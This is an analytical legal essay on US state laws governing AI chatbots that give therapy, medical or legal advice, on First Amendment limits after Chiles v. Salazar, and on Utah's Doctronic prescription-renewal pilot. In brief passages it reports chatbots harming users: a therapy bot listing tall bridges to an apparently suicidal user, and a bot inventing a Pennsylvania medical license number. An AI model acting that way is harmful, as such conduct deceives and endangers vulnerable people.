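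The count of seven depends on the definition of a ban. Hooper Lundy's *Nebraska and Maine Pass Laws Addressing Chatbots and Mental Health* reports that Nebraska forbids a chatbot service to present itself as designed to provide professional mental health care. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* reports that Idaho has a similar law, while Utah allows mental health chatbots that make the required disclosures. If the list includes Tennessee, it should also include Nebraska and Idaho. Counting only bans on the service leaves five states.

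### Is it therapy when a chatbot comforts someone?

Suppose a woman in Chicago tells a general-purpose chatbot that her marriage has ended and she feels worthless. The chatbot expresses sympathy and asks what happened. It then suggests that she write down the thought "I am worthless" and list the evidence for and against it, a standard exercise in cognitive behavioral therapy.

The Illinois definition could cover this, since the chatbot is meant to improve her mental health. The company's best defense is the exemption for self-help materials. A workbook with the same exercise would clearly qualify, but it is less certain that a conversation about her marriage is "material" or an "educational resource". The act leaves that question to the department and the courts.

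The company would have a better defense in Nevada, because nobody specifically programmed a general chatbot to provide mental health care. A regulator might reply that developers deliberately train their models to respond well to people in distress. But if that training created liability, a company could reduce its risk by making its model worse at handling a crisis. Tennessee's law would not apply unless the company had presented the chatbot as a mental health professional. In Colorado, the chatbot's own statements also matter, because the law covers claims in an AI system's outputs.

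A lot therefore depends on how a product is marketed, and at least one sponsor intended this. In *Testimony of Representative Amy D. Kuhn introducing LD 2082*, Kuhn (2026) told Maine legislators that the ban was aimed at therapy apps "which you can find readily in your app store". Her examples were Ash, Counselr and My Pocket Therapist, the last of which lets users choose among at least ten kinds of therapy.

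Treating these apps differently is defensible. Someone who opens an app called My Pocket Therapist is more likely to use it in place of a therapist, and courts have long considered a customer's reliance when deciding whether an unlicensed provider practiced law. But a distinction based on an app's description is easy to evade, because the company can quickly change the description.

Some companies responded quickly. In September 2025, the Associated Press reported that Earkick had stopped calling its chatbot a counselor and now called it a chatbot for self-care. People in Illinois who tried to download Ash got a message urging them to complain to their legislators. Neither change clearly helped users. Earkick's users had much the same bot under a new description, and people who couldn't get Ash could still use a general chatbot that the law may not cover.

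### California's AB 489, clause by clause

AB 489, in force since January 2026, covers many more professions than the therapy laws, but it only concerns false credentials. The text in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) has five working parts:

1. It applies to every profession licensed under the "healing arts" division of the state's Business and Professions Code. That division includes veterinarians as well as doctors, nurses and psychologists, but not lawyers.
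2. The licensing board for the profession has jurisdiction. It can ask a court for an injunction or restraining order, and it keeps its other powers.
3. Existing bans on using a professional title without a license now apply to anyone who "develops or deploys" an AI system that uses the title in its "advertising or functionality".
4. AI may not use any "term, letter, or phrase" implying that a licensed human is providing its advice.
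5. Each use is a separate violation.

The third part fills the gap in Pennsylvania's case, where the company itself never claimed to be a psychiatrist. In California, the system's use of the title would be enough, and "functionality" seems to include a bot's chat messages. The clause may also apply to two companies at once. If a startup builds a fake doctor on another firm's model, the startup deployed the system and the other firm arguably developed it. A company could still claim immunity under Section 230 if a user wrote the title.

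The fourth part is narrower than it looks because it permits a bot to say "I am an AI, and you have dysautonomia," which does not imply that a licensed human is involved. The wording also weakens Scott Winters's claim under this law, since an authoritative tone is not a term or phrase. The fifth part specifies how to count violations, which New York's practice act left to a hearing officer, but AB 489 sets no new fine and relies on the penalties in existing law.

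The law's effect depends heavily on the boards. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2025) lists plans for a newsletter article and for work with the state's consumer affairs department on an enforcement code. If the boards publish counts under that code, outsiders could see how many complaints the boards receive and how they handle them. A platform with fake doctors, nurses and psychologists would fall under several boards, and each might wait for another to act.

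The same analysis lists the bill's sponsors as the California Medical Association and SEIU California, a labor union. Doctors have a commercial interest in restricting chatbots, and the dentists on North Carolina's board got into legal trouble for suppressing competition. But AB 489 is a mild restriction, because a company can still offer cheaper advice than a doctor as long as it does not pretend a doctor is giving it. A judge rather than a board would decide whether to issue an injunction.

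### New York's S7263: liability for the advice itself

S7263 is a bill that has not become law. Its title refers to chatbots "impersonating" licensed professionals, but its main provision would apply even to a bot that never claimed a license. The version that Dechert (2026) describes would bar a chatbot's owner, operator or deployer from letting it give "any substantive response, information, or advice", or take any action, if licensing laws would forbid an unlicensed human to do the same. Users could sue for actual damages, and for their legal costs if the violation was willful. The operator would have to tell users they were talking to AI, but this notice would not protect it from liability.

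New York's amended bill, *Senate Bill S7263A* (New York State Senate, 2025), covers professions including medicine, veterinary medicine, engineering and architecture. *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice* (Yolin, 2026) explains that the legal profession is covered through a separate statute and that the bill excludes developers that merely license their technology to others. The startup with the fake doctor would be liable but, unlike under AB 489, the firm that supplied its model would not.

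The bill would remove two of the obstacles Winters faces in California. He would not have to show that software can practice medicine, because the test is whether a human who gave the same advice would have needed a license. He would also have a direct claim for damages instead of relying on negligence per se, but he would still have to prove that the advice caused his injury.

But the bill does not settle where general information ends and professional advice begins. *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026), an opinion article in Bloomberg Government, objects that courts would have to guess. That is fair, although courts already have to guess when the adviser is human. Enforcement by private plaintiffs is a bigger problem. New York's broad definition of medicine is tolerable because prosecutors ignore casual advice, but private plaintiffs would have no reason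 to show the same restraint toward an AI company. Only people who had suffered actual damages could sue, but a cautious company might still block most medical questions from New York.

The bill passed a Senate committee 6–0, according to StateScoop, and in March 2026 it reached the last stage before a floor vote. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) shows that it went to the Senate Rules Committee on June 5, 2026, and lists no later action. If the legislature does not pass it before the two-year session ends on December 31, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

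### Protection or access?

Professional groups and licensing officials mostly support these laws. Maine's licensing department backed the state's therapy ban, according to testimony by its deputy commissioner, Lunner. Spurwink, a mental health care provider, helped draft the ban, according to an opinion article in the Sun Journal. Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* reports that the sponsors of New York's bill relied on warnings from the American Psychological Association.

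They base their case partly on examples of dangerous answers. Kuhn described a test in which researchers told a therapy chatbot that they had just lost a job, then asked which New York bridges were taller than 25 meters. The chatbot listed the heights of nearby bridges. A competent therapist would have noticed the risk of suicide. The test shows that at least one product marketed for therapy could fail badly, but it doesn't show how often such products fail or whether their users do worse than people with no help.

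Opponents emphasize access. Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that Nevada could prematurely deny people a "safe and effective treatment". This assumes that the treatment works, which is the main thing a regulator would want to know. Kuhn conceded that some people use the apps because they cannot find or afford a therapist, or because they need help while theirs is asleep, but said that a person in crisis at night should call 988, the national crisis line. That is good advice for an emergency, but it does little for someone with mild anxiety who is on a long waiting list.

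The best evidence for opponents of the bans is a randomized trial at Dartmouth, which Michael Heinz and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. Among 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, those given access to Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, improved more than those on a waiting list. Researchers monitored the conversations, so the trial does not show that an unsupervised app is safe. But it suggests that a total ban could keep a useful product from people who would otherwise get no treatment.

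Some of the laws would allow such a product. Rhode Island exempts AI that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared. Vermont lets professionals prescribe or recommend FDA-authorized software, and both states exempt approved research. Illinois has no express exemption for FDA-authorized software or approved research. The Rhode Island and Vermont approach seems better, because it gives a company a reason to test its product and a legal way to offer it if the results are good.

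It is too early to judge the five 2026 therapy laws by their enforcement, since none took effect before June. The changes at Ash and Earkick show only that companies noticed the two older laws. A better test would be whether people in Illinois who lost access to an app found a therapist, turned to a general chatbot or stopped looking for help.

### Could Congress or the president override these laws?

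Republicans in Washington have tried to get Congress to override state AI laws. In 2025, the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many of these laws, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. That December, President Trump signed an executive order in which he told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify those it considered too burdensome. He also asked for a proposal that Congress could pass.

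An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Congress does not appear to have passed a general override as of early December 2026, and Ruder still listed the seven therapy laws as bans in November. A court could also strike down one of these laws on free speech grounds, an issue that *Chiles v. Salazar* makes more pressing. Kuhn warned Maine's legislators in February that no court had tested such restrictions on therapy apps.

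Whether a future override would apply to licensing law depends on how Congress defined a state AI law. The House's moratorium spared general laws that treated AI the same as comparable systems. Under a rule like that, an ordinary practice act would probably survive because it does not mention AI. Nevada's and Tennessee's laws would clearly be at risk. Illinois could defend its main ban as a general rule against unlicensed therapy that mentions AI only as one way of providing it, but its limits on how therapists use AI would be harder to defend. California could argue that AB 489 merely holds bots to the same rule on titles as people.

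An override might therefore remove the clearest rules and leave states with practice acts written for humans.

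## Chiles v. Salazar: free speech limits on licensing advice

Courts could strike down some of the state laws on AI therapy and false credentials even if Congress leaves them alone. The First Amendment, which binds the states as well as Congress, forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". A surgeon's license governs conduct, such as what she does with a scalpel, but an advice bot only produces words, as Ronald Hines did when he emailed pet owners. A state that punishes such advice has to show that it is regulating a profession and not censoring speech.

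### Three levels of scrutiny

Courts use three main tests for laws that may restrict speech, and the choice of test often decides the case.

| Test | Typical use | What the law must do |
|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | Rules about conduct | Have a rational connection to a legitimate interest |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Rules about speech that do not depend on its topic or message | Directly serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary |
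| Strict scrutiny | Rules that depend on the topic or message | Be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |

Under the two stricter tests, the government has the burden of proof. Few laws survive strict scrutiny.

A speech rule is "content-based" if it depends on the topic or message, as a ban on discussing antidepressants with patients would. If a state let therapists recommend antidepressants but not advise against them, its rule would also discriminate by viewpoint, which courts almost never allow. Courts usually don't apply strict scrutiny to restrictions on a few long-established categories of speech, including fraud and defamation.

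### Professional speech before 2026

For a long time, judges tended to give professionals' speech less protection. In 1992 the Supreme Court upheld a Pennsylvania law that required doctors to give women certain information before an abortion. The lead opinion treated the doctors' speech as part of medical practice, which the state could reasonably regulate. Some lower courts went further and treated professional speech as a separate category with less protection. In 2014, for instance, a federal appeals court applied intermediate scrutiny to New Jersey's ban on conversion therapy, which tries to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity.

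The Supreme Court rejected the separate category in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required certain crisis pregnancy centers to post notices saying that the state paid for qualifying abortions. The Court saw no persuasive reason to exempt professional speech from the ordinary rules. It recognized two situations in which a state has more freedom, but neither depends on whether the speaker has a license:

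- The state may require businesses to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about their services.
- The state may regulate conduct, including professional conduct, even if this incidentally restricts some speech.

After *NIFLA*, states defended their rules by arguing that advice or therapy was conduct rather than speech. Texas lost with this argument against Hines, but Colorado won with it in two courts against a counselor named Kaley Chiles.

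### What the Court decided

Chiles has a Colorado counseling license and treats clients only by talking to them. A 2019 Colorado law forbids licensed counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, but lets them offer acceptance and support, or help with a gender transition. Chiles said some of her young clients wanted help that the law prohibits. She sued before the state took any action against her. The lower courts held that the law regulated professional conduct and needed only a rational basis.

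On March 31, 2026, the Supreme Court disagreed by a vote of 8 to 1 in *Chiles v. Salazar*. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that Colorado could not turn Chiles's speech into conduct by calling it a treatment. The incidental-speech rule did not help Colorado either. It applies to speech closely tied to a separate illegal act, such as offering contraband for sale, and to laws unrelated to any message, such as a ban on outdoor fires that also stops someone from burning a flag. Colorado's law fit neither category because it let Chiles express one view of her clients' sexuality and forbade the opposite view.

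The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to apply a tougher test (Howe, 2026, *Supreme Court sides with therapist in challenge to Colorado's ban*). It did not strike down the law. Chiles did not object to the ban on physical techniques, so that part was not in dispute.

Colorado also argued that states have always regulated bad care, even when the care consists of speech. It relied on three kinds of law, and Gorsuch distinguished each from the ban:

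1. Licensing laws have traditionally set the qualifications for entering a profession. They do not entitle a state to dictate a professional's point of view. Besides, the first state bill to license counselors apparently passed only in 1976.
2. Informed-consent laws make doctors explain the risks of a physical procedure that would be an assault without the patient's consent. Chiles performs no procedure.
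3. Malpractice law requires patients to prove that a breach of duty injured them, which leaves some room for protected speech. Colorado could fine Chiles without showing that she had hurt anyone.

The passage on licensing, which matters most for advice bots, suggests that an ordinary license requirement is easier to defend under the First Amendment than Colorado's ban, but Gorsuch did not say which test such a requirement has to pass. A practice act restricts people without a license, whereas Colorado's ban restricted only license holders. Colorado conceded that an unlicensed life coach could lawfully say what Chiles could not, and a chatbot company's position is closer to the life coach's than to hers.

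### Kagan's open question and Jackson's dissent

Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, agreed with the majority but wrote separately about laws that depend on the content of speech without taking a side. She thought they raised a "different and more difficult question". Rules about medical care often have to refer to what doctors say, but many pose little risk that the state is suppressing ideas. She suggested that strict scrutiny may be unnecessary in such cases, but did not decide the question.

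Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented. In her view, talk therapy is a medical treatment, and a state that sets standards for treatments restricts the therapist's speech only incidentally. Her strongest argument is that standards of care always favor one viewpoint. For example, a state can surely forbid a doctor to encourage a patient's suicide, or a dietitian to tell an anorexic patient to eat less.

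Gorsuch's best reply was that when the American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental disorder, a state could, on Colorado's reasoning, have banned counselors from telling gay clients that nothing was wrong with them. Jackson answered that legislatures can change the law when medicine changes, and that a law that conflicted with medical opinion would itself be evidence of censorship. Neither point would have helped a gay client in 1952, when such a ban would have agreed with medical opinion.

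Jackson warned that *Chiles* might make treatment by speech "effectively unregulatable". Some commentators also read the decision broadly. The Center for Individual Rights' *CIR Statement on Chiles v. Salazar* says the decision closed a loophole that let states relabel speech as professional conduct. Bloomberg Law's *Chiles Alters Trajectory for Professional Speech Cases* (2026) predicted that the decision would affect other laws on medical practice, beyond conversion therapy. *With Chiles v. Salazar, the Supreme Court Weighs In on Viewpoint Discrimination*, from the law firm FBT Gibbons, calls the opinion narrow, which is closer to what the Court decided. Three justices have signaled that they might be lenient toward viewpoint-neutral rules, but states would need five.

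### Upsolve: who may advise a debtor?

A lawsuit in New York raises the question that *Chiles* left open. Debt collection accounts for about a quarter of the lawsuits filed in the state's courts, and in 70 to 90 percent of these cases the defendant never responds and loses by default. The state offers a one-page checkbox form, but it lists defenses such as unconscionability and laches (unreasonable delay), which few defendants have heard of.

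The nonprofit Upsolve wants to train volunteers to explain the form for free. They would tell a person whether to respond to the lawsuit, which boxes to check, and where to file the form. One prospective volunteer, the South Bronx pastor John Udo-Okon, collected 114 signatures from people interested in free legal advice from him. Everyone in the case agrees that the plan would be the unauthorized practice of law.

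In 2022 a federal judge applied strict scrutiny and temporarily barred New York from enforcing its ban against Upsolve. The Second Circuit vacated that order in *Upsolve, Inc. v. James* (2025). It first held that the ban, as applied to Upsolve, restricts speech. New York had argued that the ban regulates the use of legal skill, which comes before any speaking. The court replied that the state presumably would not prosecute a volunteer who worked out the advice and kept it to himself.

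But the court also held that New York's ban is content-neutral, so the ban has to pass only intermediate scrutiny. It applies to people who advise creditors as well as those who advise debtors, and it lets anyone publish a legal guide. The court thought the ban depended on the "purpose, focus, and circumstance" of the speech, not on the message.

This part of the reasoning is less convincing. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) points out that a volunteer may advise a debtor about financial strategy but commits a crime by explaining the legal side of the same debt, which looks like a distinction based on topic. New York treats creditors' and debtors' advisers alike, but that shows only that its rule is viewpoint-neutral, which puts it in Kagan's category of laws that restrict speech by topic without favoring a viewpoint.

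Judge Lewis Kaplan then applied intermediate scrutiny and dismissed the case on March 5, 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Upholds New York's Limits on Unauthorized Practice of Law* (2026) reproduces much of his opinion. He noted that Upsolve could post its whole training guide online, including the advice on when to use each defense, but could not apply it to a particular person's case, where bad advice is most likely to do harm. He accepted that New York could have required less training than a full law license, but held that intermediate scrutiny leaves that choice to the state.

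Kaplan ruled without requiring New York to produce any evidence. Hines won in Texas because the state could not prove that his kind of advice caused harm. The Institute for Justice argues in its *Supplemental Brief of Petitioners* (2026) that the two approaches conflict. The institute represents Upsolve and represented Hines, so it has an interest in finding a conflict, but the conflict seems real. If a state can win by pointing out that untrained people may give bad advice, intermediate scrutiny requires little more than rational-basis review does.

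On March 30, the day before it decided *Chiles*, the Supreme Court declined to hear Upsolve's earlier appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Debt Group's Free Speech Suit* (2026). The refusal is weak evidence of the Court's view of the merits, because Upsolve's own lawyers had told the Court that Kaplan's judgment appeared to make that appeal moot.

Upsolve has appealed again to the Second Circuit, where the Cato Institute filed its brief on June 2. The Manhattan Institute's *Amicus Brief*, also for Upsolve, says the main question is whether New York must show with evidence that the advice harms anyone. Upsolve's supporters can now quote Gorsuch on labels and on laws that depend on subject matter, while New York can quote his remark that licensing traditionally concerns qualifications. *Chiles* probably weakens the Second Circuit's reasoning more than its result,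 since the court could accept that the ban depends on content and still apply a lenient test because the ban doesn't favor a viewpoint.

History could also matter, because Gorsuch wanted evidence of a specific tradition. According to the Cato Institute, no significant restrictions on practicing law remained by the Civil War, and the American Bar Association formed its first committee on unauthorized practice only in 1930. An Illinois court rejected an unlicensed agent's brief in 1841, but that case concerned court papers rather than private advice. Medical licensing has an older record, which Jackson traces back to 1639, although many states abolished it for a time in the 1800s.

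### Is a chatbot's output speech, and whose?

All these cases involve human speakers. The best-known decision about a chatbot came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit by a mother whose 14-year-old son killed himself after talking to a Character.AI chatbot. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, but in May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando refused to dismiss the case on that ground.

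Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", the Free Speech Center reports. According to Courthouse News, she said the company had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She found the company's argument inadequate but left the question open, so the Courthouse News article goes too far when it also reports her as saying that language models are not speech. The parties later settled.

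Critics thought she should have protected the output. The free speech group FIRE argued that her order broke with a tradition of applying the First Amendment to new technology, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) called the possible result unfortunate. The output is arguably the company's speech, because the company trains the model, writes its instructions and decides what it should refuse to discuss, much as a publisher sets a policy for its writers. But no one at the company chose the particular sentence or even knew about it.

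AI companies' other defenses make a free speech defense harder. OpenAI told the court in Nippon Life's case that ChatGPT cannot have knowledge or intent because it predicts words. It would then be awkward for OpenAI to claim that a diagnosis from ChatGPT expresses the company's opinion. A company that claims the words as its own also weakens any argument under Section 230 that someone else supplied them.

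### Do users have a right to hear it?

Conway gave the company a better argument when she let it assert its *users'* right to receive the chatbot's output. That right does not depend on the chatbot having opinions, because a woman who asks about her blood pressure drug wants the answer whether a person or a machine produces it.

But a right to receive advice does not necessarily defeat a licensing law. Kaplan upheld the ban even though the people who signed Udo-Okon's petition wanted his advice. Jackson would give patients a limited right, because they cannot judge competing medical opinions themselves and they benefit only from information that meets the standard of care. This is the classic argument for licensing, applied to free speech. No other justice joined her opinion. It also concerned patients who had a licensed professional, whereas someone who cannot afford a doctor may be choosing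 between a chatbot's advice and none.

### Which rules are most likely to survive?

If courts do protect chatbot output, the rules will not all face the same test. The opinions suggest roughly this order, from the safest rule for a state to the most vulnerable:

| Rule | Likely treatment | Main problem for the state |
|---|---|---|
| No prescribing without a license | Regulation of conduct | Few, since a prescription authorizes a pharmacy to supply a drug |
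| Notice that the adviser is an AI | Lenient, if factual and uncontroversial | A long or slanted notice |
| No false claims to a license | Lenient if the claim is fraudulent | Fiction and role-play |
| Damages for injuries from bad advice | Some room for liability, as in malpractice | Proof of breach and injury |
| No individualized advice without a license | Intermediate scrutiny in the Second Circuit, unsettled after *Chiles* | Evidence of harm |
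| No AI therapy | Unsettled, possibly strict scrutiny | The treatment consists of speech |
| No advice on one side of a medical dispute | Strict scrutiny | Viewpoint discrimination |

A ban on false license claims is much easier to defend than a ban on advice because fraud is a long-standing exception to free speech protection. "Emilie's" invented Pennsylvania license number fits that exception fairly well. But in 2012 the Supreme Court refused to extend the exception to false statements in general. A state would therefore do best to target claims that could mislead someone who wants real care, and leave obvious role-play alone.

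Whether the ban on individualized advice survives a free speech challenge may also depend on what the bot produces. The Second Circuit expressly left open whether drafting court papers is speech or conduct. Illinois could therefore have a stronger case over the motion ChatGPT allegedly wrote for Graciela Dela Torre than over its opinion of her lawyer.

New York's S7263 falls between two rows of the table. Users would have to prove actual damages, as in a malpractice case, but would not have to prove that the advice was careless. The bill would therefore give speech less protection than the malpractice rules Gorsuch described.

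The AI therapy bans are more exposed to a free speech challenge. Like Chiles, a therapy bot only talks, and Gorsuch's remark about 1976 makes it hard to claim a long tradition of licensing counselors. Kaplan defended New York's ban on the ground that anyone may give legal advice after getting a license, but that defense doesn't work for a bot, which cannot get one. In Illinois, hiring a therapist would not solve the problem, because therapists may not let AI communicate therapeutically with clients, even under supervision.

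Illinois has a good answer to the charge of censorship because its law favors no opinion about sexuality, medication or marriage, and it requires a licensed professional whether or not the service uses AI. If Kagan's view prevails, that could be enough to avoid strict scrutiny. The state might still have to show that the bans prevent harm, and companies would respond with evidence like the Therabot trial. The Tennessee and Colorado laws should be easier to defend, at least when applied to false advertising, because they still let companies offer the conversation itself.

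*Chiles* also exposes narrow rules to an objection that broader ones would avoid. Suppose a state wanted to prevent another death like Bowen Wan's by forbidding bots to tell patients to stop a prescribed drug without consulting the prescriber. The rule would target a serious danger and leave most medical advice alone. But the bot could still tell a patient to keep taking the drug, so a company could accuse the state of favoring one viewpoint. A ban on all advice about prescription drugs would avoid that objection but block far more useful speech. The First Amendment restricts governments, not private companies, so OpenAI could still adopt the narrower rule itself.

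## Utah's pilots: letting AI prescribe by waiving licensing rules

A state can ban unlicensed prescribing with little First Amendment risk, so a company whose software prescribes needs the state's permission. Utah has given that permission to several companies through regulatory mitigation agreements, beginning with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions that a clinician wrote.

Utah's agreement with Doctronic suspends the ban on unlicensed practice for these prescription renewals and puts conditions on the product instead, such as which drugs it may renew and when it must hand a patient over to a doctor.

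### What Utah waived

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can suspend or relax a rule for one company's product, but only if the agency that enforces the rule also signs the agreement. For Doctronic, that agency was the state's Division of Professional Licensing.

The state announced the deal on January 6, 2026, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). But the signatures on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* are dated October 23 and 24, 2025, and Deseret News (2026) reported that the service went live that December.

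The agreement runs for twelve months and has four main parts:

- Doctronic's AI may authorize a pharmacist to renew a Utah resident's verified prescription.
- The division will not treat those renewals as unlicensed practice, as long as Doctronic keeps to the agreement.
- Some telehealth rules are softer. For example, the AI service does not have to give patients their medical records.
- The division will not discipline a clinician whose only part in a renewal is to be the named prescriber.

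The last of these is the most surprising, because a doctor who signs renewals without really reviewing them would normally risk a misconduct charge. It is also hard to reconcile with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which describes the licensing standards for the responsible professionals as "untouched".

The waiver stops only the division's enforcement. Other state agencies can still act, and an injured patient can still sue. The patient might claim negligence per se, as Scott Winters did against OpenAI, though Doctronic would reply that the state had expressly allowed the renewals.

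The waiver also does not cover Doctronic's free health chatbot. The company had run it since 2023 without any such agreement, and it had handled more than 14 million chats by the time Doctronic applied for permission to prescribe.

Utah cannot waive federal law. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that federal law technically does not let AI programs handle prescriptions either, but that the FDA had signaled it did not plan to intervene. A bill in Congress would tie AI prescribing to approval as a medical device.

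### What Utah got in return

Doctronic's AI may renew only drugs on an approved list, which originally had 192 entries. They range from vitamin E and melatonin to antidepressants, birth control and blood thinners. The AI may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

Doctors check the AI's work in three phases:

1. A Utah physician reviews every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy.
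2. Physicians review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it has gone out.
3. Physicians review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

Utah later tightened the first phase. According to the office's FAQ, doctors must now check 250 prescriptions in each group of medications before the AI can send that group's renewals straight to pharmacies. The original list sorts the drugs into nine classes. If those are the groups, doctors will check at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance.

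The larger number matters because a rare error can easily fail to appear in 250 cases. If a system made no serious mistakes in 250 renewals, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The agreement also lists the rate at which doctors agree with the AI as a benchmark but does not specify what rate Doctronic must reach.

Doctronic must report monthly how many requests the AI accepted and denied, how often doctors agreed, and any complaints or harm it knows of. It may not sell users' data or use it for advertising, even with names removed. This restriction is closer to a doctor's duty of confidentiality than anything Pennsylvania asked of Character.AI.

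The signed agreement has no insurance clause, but Utah now requires companies in the program to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI, or to insure themselves. A company that insures itself pays claims out of its own money, so an injured patient would recover little if it went bankrupt.

Doctronic had also tried, in its terms of service, to limit what patients could recover. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated May 6, quotes a clause stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". Another clause capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the first clause and lifting the cap for AI renewals. The office now says in its FAQ that companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

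### One renewal, from request to pharmacy

Suppose a man in rural Utah takes 10 milligrams of lisinopril a day for high blood pressure and has no refills left.

1. He opens a free account. Doctronic tells him that he is dealing with AI, how it will use his data and where he can complain, and he has to acknowledge this.
2. An outside service verifies his identity.
3. He photographs his pill bottle. The AI reads the label and checks that the name matches his.
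4. The AI looks him up in Surescripts, a network with records of prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, a doctor takes over.
5. The AI asks why he takes lisinopril and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new illnesses and recent lab tests.
6. The AI either approves the renewal or sends the case to a doctor. He can ask for a doctor at any point.
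7. In the first phase, a Utah physician checks an approved renewal. In later phases, the AI sends it straight to the pharmacy.
8. The pharmacist receives an order marked as coming from an AI system. She can fill it or refer it to a Doctronic physician.

The patient gets a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply. The charge is $4, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, the law firm Dinsmore's summary of the pilot.

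The photograph requirement in step 3 would have stopped John McKay, the student who ordered fluoxetine from a website in the *Hageseth* case. Fluoxetine is on Doctronic's list, but McKay had never taken it, so he would have had no bottle to photograph.

Step 5 is weaker because the lisinopril patient may not know that his kidneys have worsened since his last blood test, and the AI's list of the drugs pharmacies gave him cannot show it.

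### The medical board asks for a suspension

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the office recommending that it suspend the program immediately. Eleven of the board's fourteen members signed the letter: eight doctors and three physician assistants. The state refused the next day, in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

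The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. The state replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan and that their suggestions had led to changes. It added that the board's role was advisory, and criticized the members for writing their letter outside a public meeting. But it did not deny the board's timeline, and it had more than a month between the signing and the launch to consult the board.

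Asking the state's medical and pharmacy boards first would probably have helped. After board members publicly criticized particular drugs on the list, the office recommended removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause dangerous ones. Utah has since removed it, along with butalbital, a barbiturate used for headaches.

The board also wrote that "AI or other financial motivations" had overridden patient safety. The state denied having any financial interest in the outcome. Doctors have an interest too, since cheap AI renewals could take work from them. Utah largely avoids the antitrust problem that North Carolina's dental board had, because its medical board can only recommend, and state officials decide.

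The board's main safety argument was that every refill requires clinical judgment. A doctor may need to adjust the dose, or notice a side effect or a new drug interaction, and a patient who keeps refilling without an assessment may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years. The state replied that a physician was reviewing every renewal in the first phase. That was a good reason not to suspend the program in April, but the state did not address the later phases, when a doctor may see a renewal only after it has gone out, or not at all.

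Two weeks later, the office argued more convincingly in its memorandum that many ordinary renewals also get little thought, because a covering doctor works through a queue of requests without looking closely at recent test results. Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's approval. The board was therefore comparing Doctronic with a more careful doctor than many patients get. The office conceded, however, that there is little national data on how closely doctors review renewals.

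### Should the AI have to see a patient's health records?

The May memorandum considered whether Doctronic should need a patient's electronic health record, which may include lab results, blood pressure readings and notes from recent visits. The office considered three options:

- **A:** require the record, or a free video visit with a Doctronic clinician, before any AI renewal.
- **B:** recommend the record or the visit, let the patient decline, and write down the reason.
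- **C:** change nothing.

The office chose B. It worried that a strict requirement would exclude the people with the most to gain, citing an estimate that 22.1 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider. This is a fair objection to requiring records, but a weaker one to option A as a whole, because a patient with no records could have had the free visit instead.

The memorandum concedes that emergency rooms and pharmacies, which often work without full records, can at least see or talk to the patient. It also concedes that missing information matters most in long-term care, which is what Doctronic's service is for.

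The office's main reason for thinking option A would add little safety is less convincing. It claimed that the drug list already excluded medicines that need routine lab monitoring, yet in the same memorandum it proposes new lab requirements for drugs on the list. Patients taking the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, or the diuretic chlorthalidone, would need current results on file. If a safe renewal depends on those results, the list had not excluded every drug that needs monitoring.

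The other proposed safeguards are sensible. Before renewing a blood thinner, the AI would ask about unusual bruising, signs of bleeding in the brain, and planned surgery, and it would send the case to a doctor if the patient answered yes to any of these. The first refill would last only 30 days, and a doctor would have to see the patient around day 90. The AI could not renew short courses of steroids at all.

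The office also wanted regulators to weigh the harm from patients not taking their medicine, which it put at roughly 125,000 American deaths a year. Doctronic can prevent only some of that harm, because people also stop taking drugs over side effects or cost. Matt Pavelle, a Doctronic founder, attributed about 30 percent of the problem to trouble getting prescriptions, and his examples of that trouble included being unable to afford the drug.

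### The first five months of results

In May, the state published results for the pilot's first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the results come from Doctronic's own physicians, who reviewed the AI's conversations with patients. The article describes the sample as small but gives only percentages, so the margin of error is unclear.

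Out of every 100 requests, the figures work out roughly as follows:

| Result | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 72 |
| First doctor agreed | 66 |
| First doctor wanted more information, but a second doctor approved | 4 |
| Neither doctor approved | 2 |
| AI did not approve | 28 |

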